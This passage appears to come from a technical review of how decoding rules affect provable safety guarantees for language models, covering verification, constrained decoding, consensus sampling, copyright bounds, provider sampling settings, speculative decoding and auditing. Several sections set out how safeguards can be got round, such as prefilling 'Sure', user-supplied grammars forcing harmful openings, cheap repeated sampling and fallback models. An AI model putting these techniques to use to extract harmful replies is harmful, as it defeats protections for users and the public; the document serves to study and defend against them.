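A 32-token limit covers the opening of a reply but not harmful content that appears later in a long answer. Reasoning models' chains of thought are also far too long to explore, so *BEAVER* draws 50 chains for each of ten prompts and verifies only the answer that follows each one. For a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, 7 of the 10 toxicity prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. Any conclusion about a prompt therefore relies on a sample of chains, even though the proof about each answer is exact.

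Each proof also covers only one prompt. The manufacturing model has 7,840 possible inputs, so an auditor could check them all, but nobody can list every prompt for a chatbot. An auditor can instead verify a random sample of prompts and calculate a confidence interval for the share that are risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, *BEAVER* proved 54 of 300 prompts risky, which gives an interval of 14% to 23% for the share it could prove risky in the full set. But it left 104 prompts undecided, so the true share of risky prompts could be well above 23%.

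The verifier also needs a property that a program can check. For toxic text, the check is a classifier with a cutoff. In an earlier run on Llama 3.1 8B, raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the risky prompts from 243 to 201 out of 318. For molecules, Spieker and colleagues used a chemistry program as the check. Among the 90 prompts with at least one valid molecule in the chain, about 66% of the probability on complete outputs belonged to molecules that can't exist. For the other 110 prompts, the chain retained no valid molecule, but this doesn't prove that the model never writes one, because most of the probability was outside the chain's complete outputs.

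Small differences in the computed probabilities can also change a verdict. When *BEAVER* repeated a verification with the same settings, between 3 and 6 of the 300 verdicts changed because the server returned slightly different probabilities each time. The mathematics is exact only for the probabilities the verifier received, so a developer who wants a guarantee to hold across runs should leave a margin between the proven bound and the threshold.

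Any change to the temperature, the cutoffs or their order requires a new calculation, though not always new runs of the model. A verifier that saves the logits for each prefix can apply another rule to them, as in the shell-command example, and needs further passes only for prefixes that the new rule makes more probable. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes per logit, the logits from the 1,134 passes for an average secure-code prompt would take up about 340 megabytes. Publishing results for ten or twenty common settings would take much less computation than ten or twenty separate verifications, at least for rules that sharpen the distribution. Temperatures above 1 spread the probability over more prefixes, so they need the most new passes and leave the widest gaps.

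## Proof by construction: putting the guarantee into the decoding rule

A verifier has to redo its calculation whenever someone changes the temperature or a cutoff. Constrained decoding avoids this by assigning zero probability to every output that breaks a rule, and no later change of settings can raise it. It suits rules about form, such as requiring valid JSON, much better than rules about harm. Some newer decoding rules limit harm or copying by comparing the probabilities of several models, but their guarantees are weaker.

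### How a mask enforces a rule

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with a small task, writing a sum of odd integers whose total is even. "5+7" is valid, but "2+2" and "1+1+1" are not. Before each token, a program called a checker finds which tokens could still lead to a valid answer, and the decoder sets the probability of all the others to zero. The table assumes that each token is a single character or the end token.

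| Text so far | Allowed next | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | any digit | a sum starts with a number |
| 1 | any digit, + | ending here would give an odd total |
| 1+ | any digit | a number has to follow the plus sign |
| 1+2 | any digit | "+" or the end token would leave an even number in the sum |
| 1+221 | any digit, +, end | 1 + 221 = 222, which is even |

The checker allows a second 2 after "1+2" because the number can still become odd, as in 221.

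The empty text has a valid completion, and the decoder adds a token only if the longer text still has one, so the text has a valid completion at every step. The checker allows the end token only when the text is valid, so every reply that reaches its end token is valid.

This argument doesn't use the model's probabilities, so it holds at any temperature and for any number of draws, as with the masked "Sure". It also holds for greedy decoding and beam search, which choose only among allowed tokens. However, top-k or top-p applied before the mask may discard every allowed token, leaving the decoder with nothing to choose.

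### What the proof requires

The decoder has to apply the mask at every step, to the text it keeps. Many servers use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens at once and a large model accepts or rejects them. After a rejection, the checker has to return to its state before the rejected token. Diffusion language models, which fill several positions in parallel, need a different kind of checker. For example, after "1", a plus sign can go in either of the next two positions, but "1++" is never valid. *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks combinations of tokens instead of single tokens.

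The checker also has to be sound, meaning that it never allows an invalid output. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, distinguish soundness from completeness, meaning that the checker never rejects a valid output. An incomplete checker keeps the guarantee but can make the outputs much worse. Cao and colleagues found this with JSON, where an object's properties can come in any order but earlier exact checkers for diffusion models accepted only one. On a benchmark of calls to software tools, allowing any order raised DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 37.27% to 81.56%.

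Finally, the reply has to finish. Suppose the model's most probable digit after "1+2" is always 2. Greedy decoding then writes "1+2222…" without end. Every partial text has a valid completion, but the server eventually cuts the reply off while its last number is even. The checker can prevent this by also counting the remaining space, though a time limit is harder to plan for. With a limit of eight characters, it would allow only an odd digit after "1+22222".

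Biagiola and colleagues measured how often this matters. They had six models write TypeScript programs for 159 problems, with and without a checker for syntax and types, and stopped each attempt after 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds. The table gives averages over ten runs for two of the models. Results without the checker are in brackets.

| Model and temperature | Compiles | Passes all tests | Constrained runs that hit a limit |
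|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, T = 0.1 | 90.7% (91.8%) | 32.0% (35.7%) | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, T = 1.0 | 87.6% (83.3%) | 26.6% (28.5%) | 9.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, T = 0.1 | 94.6% (98.3%) | 67.6% (70.4%) | 4.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, T = 1.0 | 96.7% (97.6%) | 68.4% (70.4%) | 2.6% |

The proof holds at every temperature, but temperature affects the share of replies that finish. In three of the four rows, the method meant to ensure that programs compile produced fewer that did. Excluding runs that hit a limit, only 0.69% of constrained programs were invalid.

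Biagiola and colleagues blame the checker's incompleteness. For example, it does not support calls to functions that appear later in the program, so it can force the model into unlikely code that never reaches an end. In their tests of syntax checking, constrained decoding with a complete checker beat unconstrained decoding by 2.5% for a 32B model and by up to 54% for a 2B model, while incomplete checkers reduced correctness by up to 97%.

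### Why masks do not stop harmful replies

A mask needs a checker that can judge unfinished text, which is hard even for code. Nagy and colleagues note that it is undecidable in general whether an unfinished program can still meet a requirement (no program can answer this in every case), even when the requirement is easy to check on finished programs. Users of their method therefore write functions that approximate the set of valid completions.

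The main problem for harmfulness is that nearly every unfinished text has both harmless and harmful continuations. A checker that blocks a token only when no harmless continuation remains would allow the opening of a nerve agent recipe, because the reply could still turn into a refusal. By the time it blocked anything, the reply might already contain the dangerous part. A checker that blocks a token whenever some harmful continuation exists would block every token, including "Sorry". Any rule in between needs a judgement about which continuations are likely, and that judgement can be wrong.

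Format rules don't do much to prevent harm, because a valid JSON object can have a text field that contains any recipe, including a dangerous one. A developer can exclude harm completely by allowing only a fixed list of vetted replies. That suits a form or a menu, but it gives up most of what people use a chatbot for.

### What masking does to the probabilities

A mask changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs. Suppose a model begins with A 90% of the time and with B 10%. Only 1% of the probability after A leads to a valid output, while every output after B is valid. The mask can't block A, because A has a valid continuation.

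| | Starts with A | Starts with B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid outputs under plain sampling | 0.9% | 10% |
| Masking token by token | 90% | 10% |
| Plain sampling, keeping only valid whole outputs | 8.3% | 91.7% |

The last row is the model's distribution conditioned on a valid whole output, and it comes from dividing 0.9% and 10% by their sum, 10.9%. In general, the conditioned probability of a next token v is proportional to

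P(v) × Φ(v)

where Φ(v) is the probability that plain sampling completes the text correctly after v. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, call Φ the future validity. Masking treats it as 1 for every allowed token. They prove that the two methods agree at a step only if all the allowed tokens have the same future validity.

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a real model has to complete a call to a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The most likely completion, "matrix_rank", has a probability of 57.44% but doesn't exist in the installed version of the software. The second most likely, "linalg.matrix_rank", is correct and has a probability of 19.21%. The checker allows the token "matrix" because other functions start with it, but after "matrix_" it blocks "rank", which has 99.59% of the model's probability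 at that point. The most likely result is then "matrix_power", a function for a different task, whose probability rises from 0.20% to 57.70%. Correct conditioning instead lowers the probability of starting with "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%.

Li and colleagues let the decoder go back and replace earlier tokens when the checker blocks tokens that hold most of the probability. This improved accuracy over ordinary masking by up to 361% on a synthetic set of function calls, 39% on real code, and 8% on general programming problems.

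Nie and colleagues measured the difference with the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. For JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid outputs, the distance between Qwen3-8B's masked and conditioned distributions ranged from 0.174 to 0.681. For balanced brackets of length 16, it was 0.996.

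A decoder could sample exactly from the conditioned distribution by drawing whole outputs until one is valid. This takes about nine draws on average in the A and B example, but in the bracket test only about one plain sample in ten million is valid. Generating ten manufacturing plans and returning one that passes a checker is a capped version of this method. Calculating future validity exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Looking only one token ahead closed 14% of the gap in one bracket test and made results worse for some JSON formats.

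The difference between conditioning and masking matters for safety because a failure bound for plain sampling can loosen much more under masking. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every valid output by 1/P(valid), which is 1/0.109, or about 9, in the example. A failure rate of one in a million therefore rises to at most nine in a million. Masking multiplies the probability of valid outputs that start with A by 100. At each step it divides by the share of probability that it keeps, as top-p does, but that share has no minimum. For example, a user-supplied grammar that allows only "Sure" as the opening can make an opening with a probability of 0.1% certain. Developers who accept grammars from users should therefore test safety with the grammar in place.

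### Agreement among several models

Consensus sampling doesn't need a checker or a definition of harm. Kalai and colleagues assume that at least s of k models are safe, and their rule is more likely to accept a candidate reply when even the s lowest probabilities the models give it are substantial. Suppose s = 2, two safe models always reply "Sorry", and an attacker's model always replies "Sure". The two lowest probabilities of "Sure" are both 0, so the rule never accepts it. The two lowest probabilities of "Sorry" are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, and the average over all three models is 2/3. The rule accepts "Sorry" with probability 0.5 divided by 2/3, or 75%. It draws "Sorry" two thirds of the time, so each round has a 50% chance of producing an answer.

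Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on an image model by checking the outputs for hidden messages. They used three sources. Two were ordinary samples from the same model, and the third hid a fictitious card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, though with so few prompts the true rate could still be as high as 12%. It gave no answer for 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The chance of no answer after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that a single round gives an answer. Z was 0.5 here because the two ordinary sources were identical, so the predicted rates were 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The observed rates are consistent with these, given the small number of prompts.

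Models from different developers agree much less. If the safe models are a majority, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on Z that depends on the safe models' overlap, which is the sum over all replies of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each reply. With three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9^R. Bringing it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the bound on risk to 44 times the safe models' average. For long replies the overlap can be far smaller. With an overlap of 0.00003, bringing the chance of no answer below 1% would take about 300,000 rounds, and if the safe models' average risk were one in a million, the bound would be about 30%. The method therefore suits short answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no or a chemical formula. Constrained decoding can also enforce such formats.

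*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises how often the method gives no answer and proposes a variant that always gives one. If all R rounds fail, the variant takes up to s of the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the highest total probability under the most favourable k − s models. Its risk bound has an extra term of up to (1 − Z)^R, which the paper treats as negligible.

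That term is negligible only if the models overlap enough. Suppose again that one of three models belongs to an attacker and always returns the same harmful text, while the two safe models write long replies that hardly overlap. With R = 2, both rounds almost always fail and both candidates remain eligible. The harmful text has probability 1 under the attacker's model, so it is returned whenever either round draws it, which is 5/9 of the time. That is worse than picking a model at random. With more rounds, the attacker's text would have to be among the two candidates closest to acceptance, which is harder. Ordinary consensus sampling protects the user in this situation by giving no answer.

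### Distance from a model that never saw the text

Vyas and colleagues use the same kind of comparison for copyright. For each protected work C, they choose a safe model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every work C,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

As with the amplification factor, the same limit then applies to the total chance of copying C.

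Training a separate safe model for every work would be too expensive, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves and train one model on each. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. The combined model gives each output the lower of its two probabilities, divided by the sum Z of these lower values over all outputs. Suppose each model recites a memorised text from its own half 50% of the time, and the two models otherwise have the same output distribution. Each memorised text has probability 0 under one of the models, so the combined model never produces it. Every other output doubles in probability, so k = 1 bit.

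Combining two 350-million-parameter language models token by token gave an average k of 0.228 bits per token. Over 100 tokens this adds up to about 23 bits, or a factor of about seven million in probability. A typical 100-token text carries about 320 bits, so an accidental copy is almost impossible and the guarantee is still useful for copyright. *Anchored Decoding* caps the total over the whole reply and can also apply its budget one byte at a time, which lets it steer away from a memorised text at the exact character.

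For a fixed prompt, drawing n samples multiplies the bound by at most n, which matters little when the starting probability is so low. The bound is much weaker against a user who pieces a text together from many answers. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that for any k above zero, a model can meet the definition and still let a user reconstruct its whole training set with enough queries.

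For example, if the safe model answers every question with a fair coin flip, then at k = 0.1 the other model may give one answer with probability up to 0.5 × 2^0.1, or 53.6%. If it gives the true value with that probability each time someone asks about a particular bit of a protected file, the majority of about 1,050 answers is correct 99% of the time, even though no single answer copies anything.

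Cohen also shows that the two-model method can copy a work verbatim in one reply. Suppose that one model always answers a description of a poem's ideas with the poem itself, while the other gives that poem a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰. Only the poem has a positive probability under both models, so its probability after rescaling is 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Vyas and colleagues, because k depends on the prompt and is about 1,000 bits here, so the bound doesn't limit the poem's probability. Their definition with a fixed k for all prompts would rule this model out.

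Cohen also reviews other criticism. An attack called VA3 used repeated queries to make one of these methods reproduce target works, though the version it attacked differed from the original. Legal scholars object that saying you would have copied the work from somewhere else is no defence. Finding every copy and adaptation of a work in a large training set may also be impractical.

### Settings, assumptions and weights

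These guarantees differ in how much they leave to whoever chooses the settings.

| Method | Holds regardless of | Still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | temperature, cutoffs, search method and number of draws | a sound checker, a mask at every step and a finished reply |
| Consensus sampling | the definition of harm and the behaviour of the other models | enough safe models, with a low risk at the settings in use; the bound is per call |
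| Near access-freeness | what counts as a copy | the decoding rule used for the bound, a safe model for each work, and one prompt at a time |

The risk of consensus sampling therefore depends on the temperature of the models it combines. If a higher temperature makes the safe models ten times as risky, the bound also becomes ten times as high.

Near access-freeness can fail completely when someone changes the decoding rule after combining the models. Suppose that, at each of 100 steps, the combined model gives the next token of a protected text probability 0.55 and another token 0.45, while the safe model has the two probabilities swapped. The difference is 0.29 bits per token, and plain sampling from the combined model reproduces the text with a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. Greedy decoding reproduces it every time from the combined model but never from the safe model.

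All three methods also work only if the operator runs them. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the mask or run one of the models alone, just as they can leave out the adaptive temperature for unlearned models. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their combined model may contain a full description of its training data, because their method limits only the model's output.

Differential privacy builds its guarantee into training. Developers add random noise so that including or removing one training item changes the probability of any set of weights by at most a factor of about e^ε. The same guarantee covers any text generated from the weights, whatever the decoding rule. Cohen uses this to protect users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. If each protected work influences at most one training item, the chance of copying is at most about e^ε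 × β × N, where β is the user's chance of copying without that access and N is the number of protected works that the training data draws on. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and β of one in a billion, the bound is about 3%. Cohen considers the result mostly theoretical because the bound grows with N.

Differential privacy limits what a model learns from any single item. It would not stop the model from learning a dangerous synthesis route that appears in many documents, so it is a poor substitute for a guarantee against harmful replies.

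## Observation: who sets the decoding rule in deployed systems

On a commercial service, the provider runs the model and decides whether to use a mask or another safeguard. Users can change only the settings that the provider's interface accepts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has removed most of these settings since 2025. Removing them makes a guarantee easier to state, because it has fewer decoding rules to cover, but harder for outsiders to test.

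### Sampling settings on commercial services

Anthropic restricted decoding settings in stages. According to its *Release Notes*, a request to Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, can set temperature or top-p but not both. Anthropic kept that restriction for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The larger change came with Claude Opus 4.7, which launched on April 16, 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.7* from AWS, the Amazon cloud business that sells access to Claude. According to Anthropic's migration guide for developers, Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. Anthropic recommends steering the model through the prompt instead, and gives no reason for the change in the guide.

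Anthropic has since extended the restriction to other models. The *Claude Platform release notes* warn that each of the three settings can cause an error on Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for models released in November 2026, tells developers to omit all three. Sonnet 4.6 evidently still accepts non-default values, since the release notes describe what happens when a request uses one.

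According to Schmalbach, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores decoding settings. But a code sample in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature of an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to 0.

| Model | What happens to temperature, top-p and top-k |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | users can set temperature or top-p, not both |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | apparently still adjustable |
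| Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Sonnet 5 | any non-default value returns an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | each setting can return an error |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | developers should omit all three |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google's sample code sets the temperature |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | ignored, according to Schmalbach |
| Open-weight models | whoever runs the model sets everything |

For Claude models that accept the settings, AWS's *Request and Response* lists a default temperature of 1 within a range of 0 to 1, a default top-p of 0.999, and a top-k that is off by default and can go up to 500. These defaults are close to plain sampling. A top-p of 0.999 can raise the probability of a 100-token reply by a factor of at most 1.11, and that of a 1,000-token reply by a factor of at most 2.7. In the earlier example, this cutoff only just excludes "Sure".

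Even on the older models, users could not reach the temperatures of 1.2 or 2 at which other researchers saw refusals weaken. For a prompt like the one in the example, no setting in AWS's range can raise the probability of "Sure" noticeably above 0.1%. The settings matter more for a prompt whose single most likely opening is harmful, because a lower temperature makes failure more likely. Removing the control prevents users from lowering the temperature on such prompts, but it also prevents auditors from identifying those prompts.

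An auditor who tries to change a deployed model's temperature may not notice that the setting has no effect. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic's own interface returns an error, but OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores temperature, top-p and top-k without one. A temperature sweep from 0 to 1 through such a service would give similar results at every setting, and the auditor might conclude that the model's safety doesn't depend on temperature. A simple control is to ask for a random word 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at temperature 1. If the two sets of answers are equally varied, the service is probably ignoring the setting.

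### What users can still change

Until recently, developers could write the first words of a Claude reply and have the model continue from there, a technique called prefilling. In the example, prefilling "Sure" raises the probability of the harmful reply from 0.001 under plain sampling to 1. Opus 4.7 and later models return an error for prefilling too. On prompts where a refusal is by far the most likely opening, losing prefilling probably matters much more than losing control of temperature.

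Developers can still ask for replies in a format they supply, and Anthropic suggests this as a substitute for prefilling. Like any user-supplied grammar, such a format can force an unlikely opening.

Developers can also choose an effort level, from low to max, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. The default is high on Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 but medium on Opus 5.5. Developers can switch thinking off on Opus 5 at high effort or below, while on Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 it is always on. Jiang and colleagues found that forcing a small DeepSeek model to skip its reasoning made it much safer. Claude may not respond in the same way, or even in the same direction. But a safety figure for Opus 5 reported without the effort level and thinking setting may omit the most important part of the decoding rule.

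A reply can also come from different weights than the ones in the request. Anthropic runs classifiers that block some requests, and developers can have a blocked request automatically sent to another model. For Fable 5.2, the permitted substitutes are Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Suppose that the classifiers block 99% of attempts at some harmful request, the main model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of the rest, and the substitute gives one to 1% of the attempts it receives. The overall failure rate is

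0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.991%

Almost all of it comes from the substitute, so a guarantee for the main model would say very little about this service.

AWS adds that a classifier can stop a reply after the user has received part of it. The interface then labels the whole reply a refusal. An evaluator who counts these replies as passes without reading the partial text could miss harmful content.

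### Defaults on open weights

People who run open-weight models control every decoding setting but often leave some unset. Modular's model-serving software uses the values the user sets and takes the rest from the model's configuration or the software's built-in defaults. The developer who publishes the weights can therefore choose the decoding rule that most users will run by setting it in the configuration file.

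"Default settings" is ambiguous because a model's configuration can differ from a program's built-in values, such as llama-server's top-p of 0.95. An auditor who reports results "at default settings" should list the values the program used.

### Why temperature 0 does not give identical replies

In practice, greedy decoding doesn't always return the same reply to the same prompt, though in theory it should. Anthropic warns developers in its guide that temperature 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models.

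The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would round 1,230 + 4 to 1,230, and adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that adding the same eight numbers in random orders gave 102 different totals.

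Thinking Machines found that parallel processing on graphics chips isn't the main reason a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt at temperature zero. Many engineers blame it because the parts of a chip may finish in a different order each time. But when the company's researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a chip, every result was exactly the same. They explain that a language model's forward pass doesn't need any operation that depends on which part finishes first.

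The same prompt can give different results mainly because of other users' requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the software divides long sums between the parts of the chip. The prompt therefore gets slightly different logits when the server is busy than when it is quiet. The server would return the same results if exactly the same set of requests arrived again, but a user can't control or see what others send. Batching may partly explain Larsen's finding that the safety label changed for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0, though errors by the judge also contributed.

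Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

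Rounding can change a greedy choice only when the top tokens are nearly tied. If rounding shifts no logit by more than δ, the top token stays on top whenever it leads by more than 2δ. In the example, "Sorry" leads "Unfortunately" by 4.6, far more than rounding is likely to shift it. An auditor with the weights can record the top token's lead at every step and identify the stable replies. If the model commits to refusing in its first few tokens, the refusal may be very stable even if its later wording varies.

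A long answer is more likely to reach a near-tie somewhere, and everything after that point can differ. If a harmful continuation appeared only after the rarer branch, like the 8 in 1,000 above, a single greedy run would produce it 0.8% of the time, and at least one of 100 independent runs would produce it 55% of the time.

Thinking Machines' remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the software uses the same procedure for every batch. For attention, the operation in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, the software normally splits the work into however many pieces keep the chip busy. The modified version fixes the size of the pieces instead, so a sum over 1,000 elements, for example, always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical.

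Repeatable inference is slower. In a test with 1,000 short replies from an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version took 55, and an improved one took 42. Thinking Machines had not yet put much work into making it faster. Results are repeatable only within one setup, because a different chip or software version can change them.

The same rounding differences affect training. In reinforcement learning, one program typically generates the replies and another updates the weights, and the two can give slightly different probabilities to the same text. In a Thinking Machines experiment on mathematics problems, training collapsed partway through when the researchers ignored this difference, and went smoothly when they corrected for it or made the two programs agree exactly. So even before deployment, the distribution a developer trains may differ slightly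 from the one its servers sample from.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves time because the large model checks several of the small model's proposed tokens in a single pass, instead of running one pass per token. This raises a safety question because the small model may have had much weaker safety training.

In theory the small model has no influence on the final probabilities. Let P(x) be the large model's probability for token x, after any temperature and cutoffs, and Q(x) the small model's. The server accepts a proposed token with probability

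min(1, P(x) / Q(x))

In speculative decoding, the small model proposes token x with probability Q(x), and accepted proposals give x a total probability of min(P(x), Q(x)). If the procedure rejects the proposed token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, P(x) − Q(x)). The probability of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, P(x) − Q(x)) over all tokens, so replacements add exactly max(0, P(x) − Q(x)) to the probability of x, for a total of P(x).

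Suppose that the small model is badly trained and begins with "Sure" 40% of the time.

| Opening | Large model | Small model | From accepted proposals | From replacements | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 98.9% | 50% | 50% | 48.9% | 98.9% |
| "Unfortunately" | 1.0% | 10% | 1.0% | 0 | 1.0% |
| "Sure" | 0.1% | 40% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% |

The server accepts only one in 400 of the "Sure" proposals. The check is simpler under greedy decoding, where the server accepts a proposed token only if the large model ranks it first.

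Some servers use a looser check, called typical acceptance, which accepts more proposals and therefore runs faster. The proof doesn't cover this check. As an extreme example, suppose a server accepts any token to which the large model gives at least 0.05%. It would accept all three openings every time, so the output would follow the small model's probabilities, and "Sure" would appear 40% of the time instead of 0.1%.

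*Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether such leakage happens in practice. It compared replies from large models alone with replies from the same models using speculative decoding in vLLM, all at temperature 0. The 953 test prompts included harmful requests, jailbreak attempts, questions that test for bias and truthfulness, and general knowledge questions as a control. The main experiment covered three pairs of Llama and Qwen models with 16,783 samples, and an expansion added 48,072 samples.

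With the strict check, 90.66% of 2,859 replies matched the large model's replies character for character. Kadadekar attributes the mismatches to rounding. The safety label changed for only ten replies (0.35%). With typical acceptance, the label changed for 2 to 4 of the 953 prompts for each pair of models, in no consistent direction.

For the most demanding test, Kadadekar deliberately trained a small model to prefer harmful answers. All 4,006 replies were identical to those with an ordinary small model. The theory predicts this result for greedy decoding, and it is useful evidence that vLLM implements the check correctly. Across the comparisons, the largest change in refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, was equivalent to a drop from 79% to 78%.

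The screen rules out large effects but not small ones. For each pair of models, the main experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 to 8 percentage points or more, so it would miss a rise in failures from 0.1% to 1%. Kadadekar chose the pass mark for one criterion after seeing the data and acknowledges this as a weakness, though the results would also have passed a standard mark.

Another 4,006 of the expansion samples came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which refused 83.9% of AdvBench requests. Kadadekar did not run that model without speculative decoding, so the effect of the small model, if any, is unknown. The published interval of 80.9% to 86.4% is also too narrow because the 700 replies behind it are not independent. They come from 100 prompts under seven configurations, which give nearly the same replies at temperature 0. With 100 independent prompts, the interval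 would be roughly 76% to 90%.

Kadadekar makes no claim about temperatures above 0, other serving software, other model families or newer designs that propose several alternative continuations at once. The findings therefore don't cover services that sample at a temperature near 1, where a loose check could let the small model affect the output most. A developer could test that case by repeating the comparison with many samples per prompt at the temperature in use.

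### The provider also chooses the random numbers

The random numbers used in sampling are also part of the decoding rule. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how the company is changing the source of these numbers to comply with the European Union's AI Act. When a model chooses between several suitable words, a random number normally determines the choice, but with the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it. Anyone who has the key can check whether the words in a text match the choices Claude would have made.

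Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, which makes no difference to the players. The comparison is fair for a single game but may be less accurate for someone who plays many times, because starting from the same digit would give the same moves.

In the extreme case where the watermark key and the preceding words fully determine each choice, the reply would always open with "Sure" for about one harmful prompt in a thousand and never for the others. The average failure rate would still be 0.1%, but 100 attempts at one prompt would all give the same reply, as with a reused random seed. A real watermark may well mix in fresh randomness. Auditors can check by sending the same prompt many times, preferably one that allows many answers, and counting the different replies.

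The November 2026 release notes add that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark when a request changes the temperature, top-p or top-k. The watermark is therefore another property of a model's output that depends on the decoding settings.

### Who sets the number of attempts

Fixing the temperature does not limit how many times an attacker can sample replies. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5. A request with 100 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including thinking, costs about one cent. If a harmful reply appears once in 10,000 draws, an attacker has a 50% chance of seeing one within about 6,930 draws, which cost about $72.

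A provider can also limit repetition by setting rate limits, watching for repeated harmful requests and closing accounts. Since October 2026, companies that resell Claude can tell Anthropic which of their customers sent each request, so that Anthropic can restrict one customer without blocking the whole company. These measures reduce n in the formula for repeated sampling, although someone with several accounts can get around them. With open weights, only the cost of computing limits n.

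A published failure rate for a commercial model should give the number of attempts per prompt. A useful description might read "Claude Opus 5, default sampling, high effort, thinking on, no substitute model, 100 attempts per prompt". Evaluators should publish results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts separately, since a single average doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts.

### Checking the decoding rule from outside

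Users generally have to trust a provider's claim that it runs certain weights at certain settings. If the weights are public, users can test the claim.

The simplest check compares frequencies. An auditor runs the public weights to find a prompt with two likely openings, say at 70% and 30%, and then sends that prompt to the provider many times. The less likely opening should appear in 30% of replies at T = 1 and in 19.6% at T = 0.6. About 180 draws are enough to tell the two temperatures apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

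Cutoffs show up as missing tokens. If a token with 5% probability never appears in 100 draws, the provider is almost certainly excluding it, since plain sampling would miss it only 0.6% of the time. Detecting a top-p of 0.999 takes thousands of draws because the excluded tokens are rare.

Comparing whole replies at temperature 0 works badly, although it looks easier. In the Feynman test, no reply appeared more than 78 times in 1,000, so two honest runs would have matched at most 7.8% of the time. An auditor who treated every mismatch as cheating would accuse almost every honest provider.

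A better method is to check the provider's reply one token at a time. The auditor runs the public weights on that exact text and checks at each step whether the chosen token was the most probable or nearly tied for it. An early difference then doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. "New York City" would pass because rounding alone can produce it, but a token much less probable than the top choice would fail. Checking is also faster than generating, since the model can process a finished text in one pass.

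The tolerance is hard to set. If it is too strict, honest providers fail the check, and if it is too loose, a provider could switch to a cheaper version of the model without detection. In one of Kadadekar's experiments, changing only the number format of the calculations altered 36% to 53% of the output bytes, but no safety measure changed meaningfully. A tolerance strict enough to catch that change might also flag servers that were merely busy. Software that gives the same result at every batch size would remove much of the problem, if the auditor uses the same chips and software version.

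To check sampled replies, the auditor also needs the random numbers. In the dart example, a dart at 0.42 has to give "Sorry", so a provider that recorded 0.42 and returned "Sure" would fail the check. But a provider that chooses its own darts could try several and report the one that gives the reply it wants. The random numbers should therefore come from a source that the provider fixes in advance and can't change later, such as a key it has publicly committed to.

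Anthropic's watermark key resembles such a source, but the company keeps both the key and the weights secret. Its planned detection service would show only whether Claude was probably involved in a text, not the temperature or cutoffs used. The absence of a watermark is also weak evidence that Claude was not involved, because the text may be too short, too factual or heavily rewritten.

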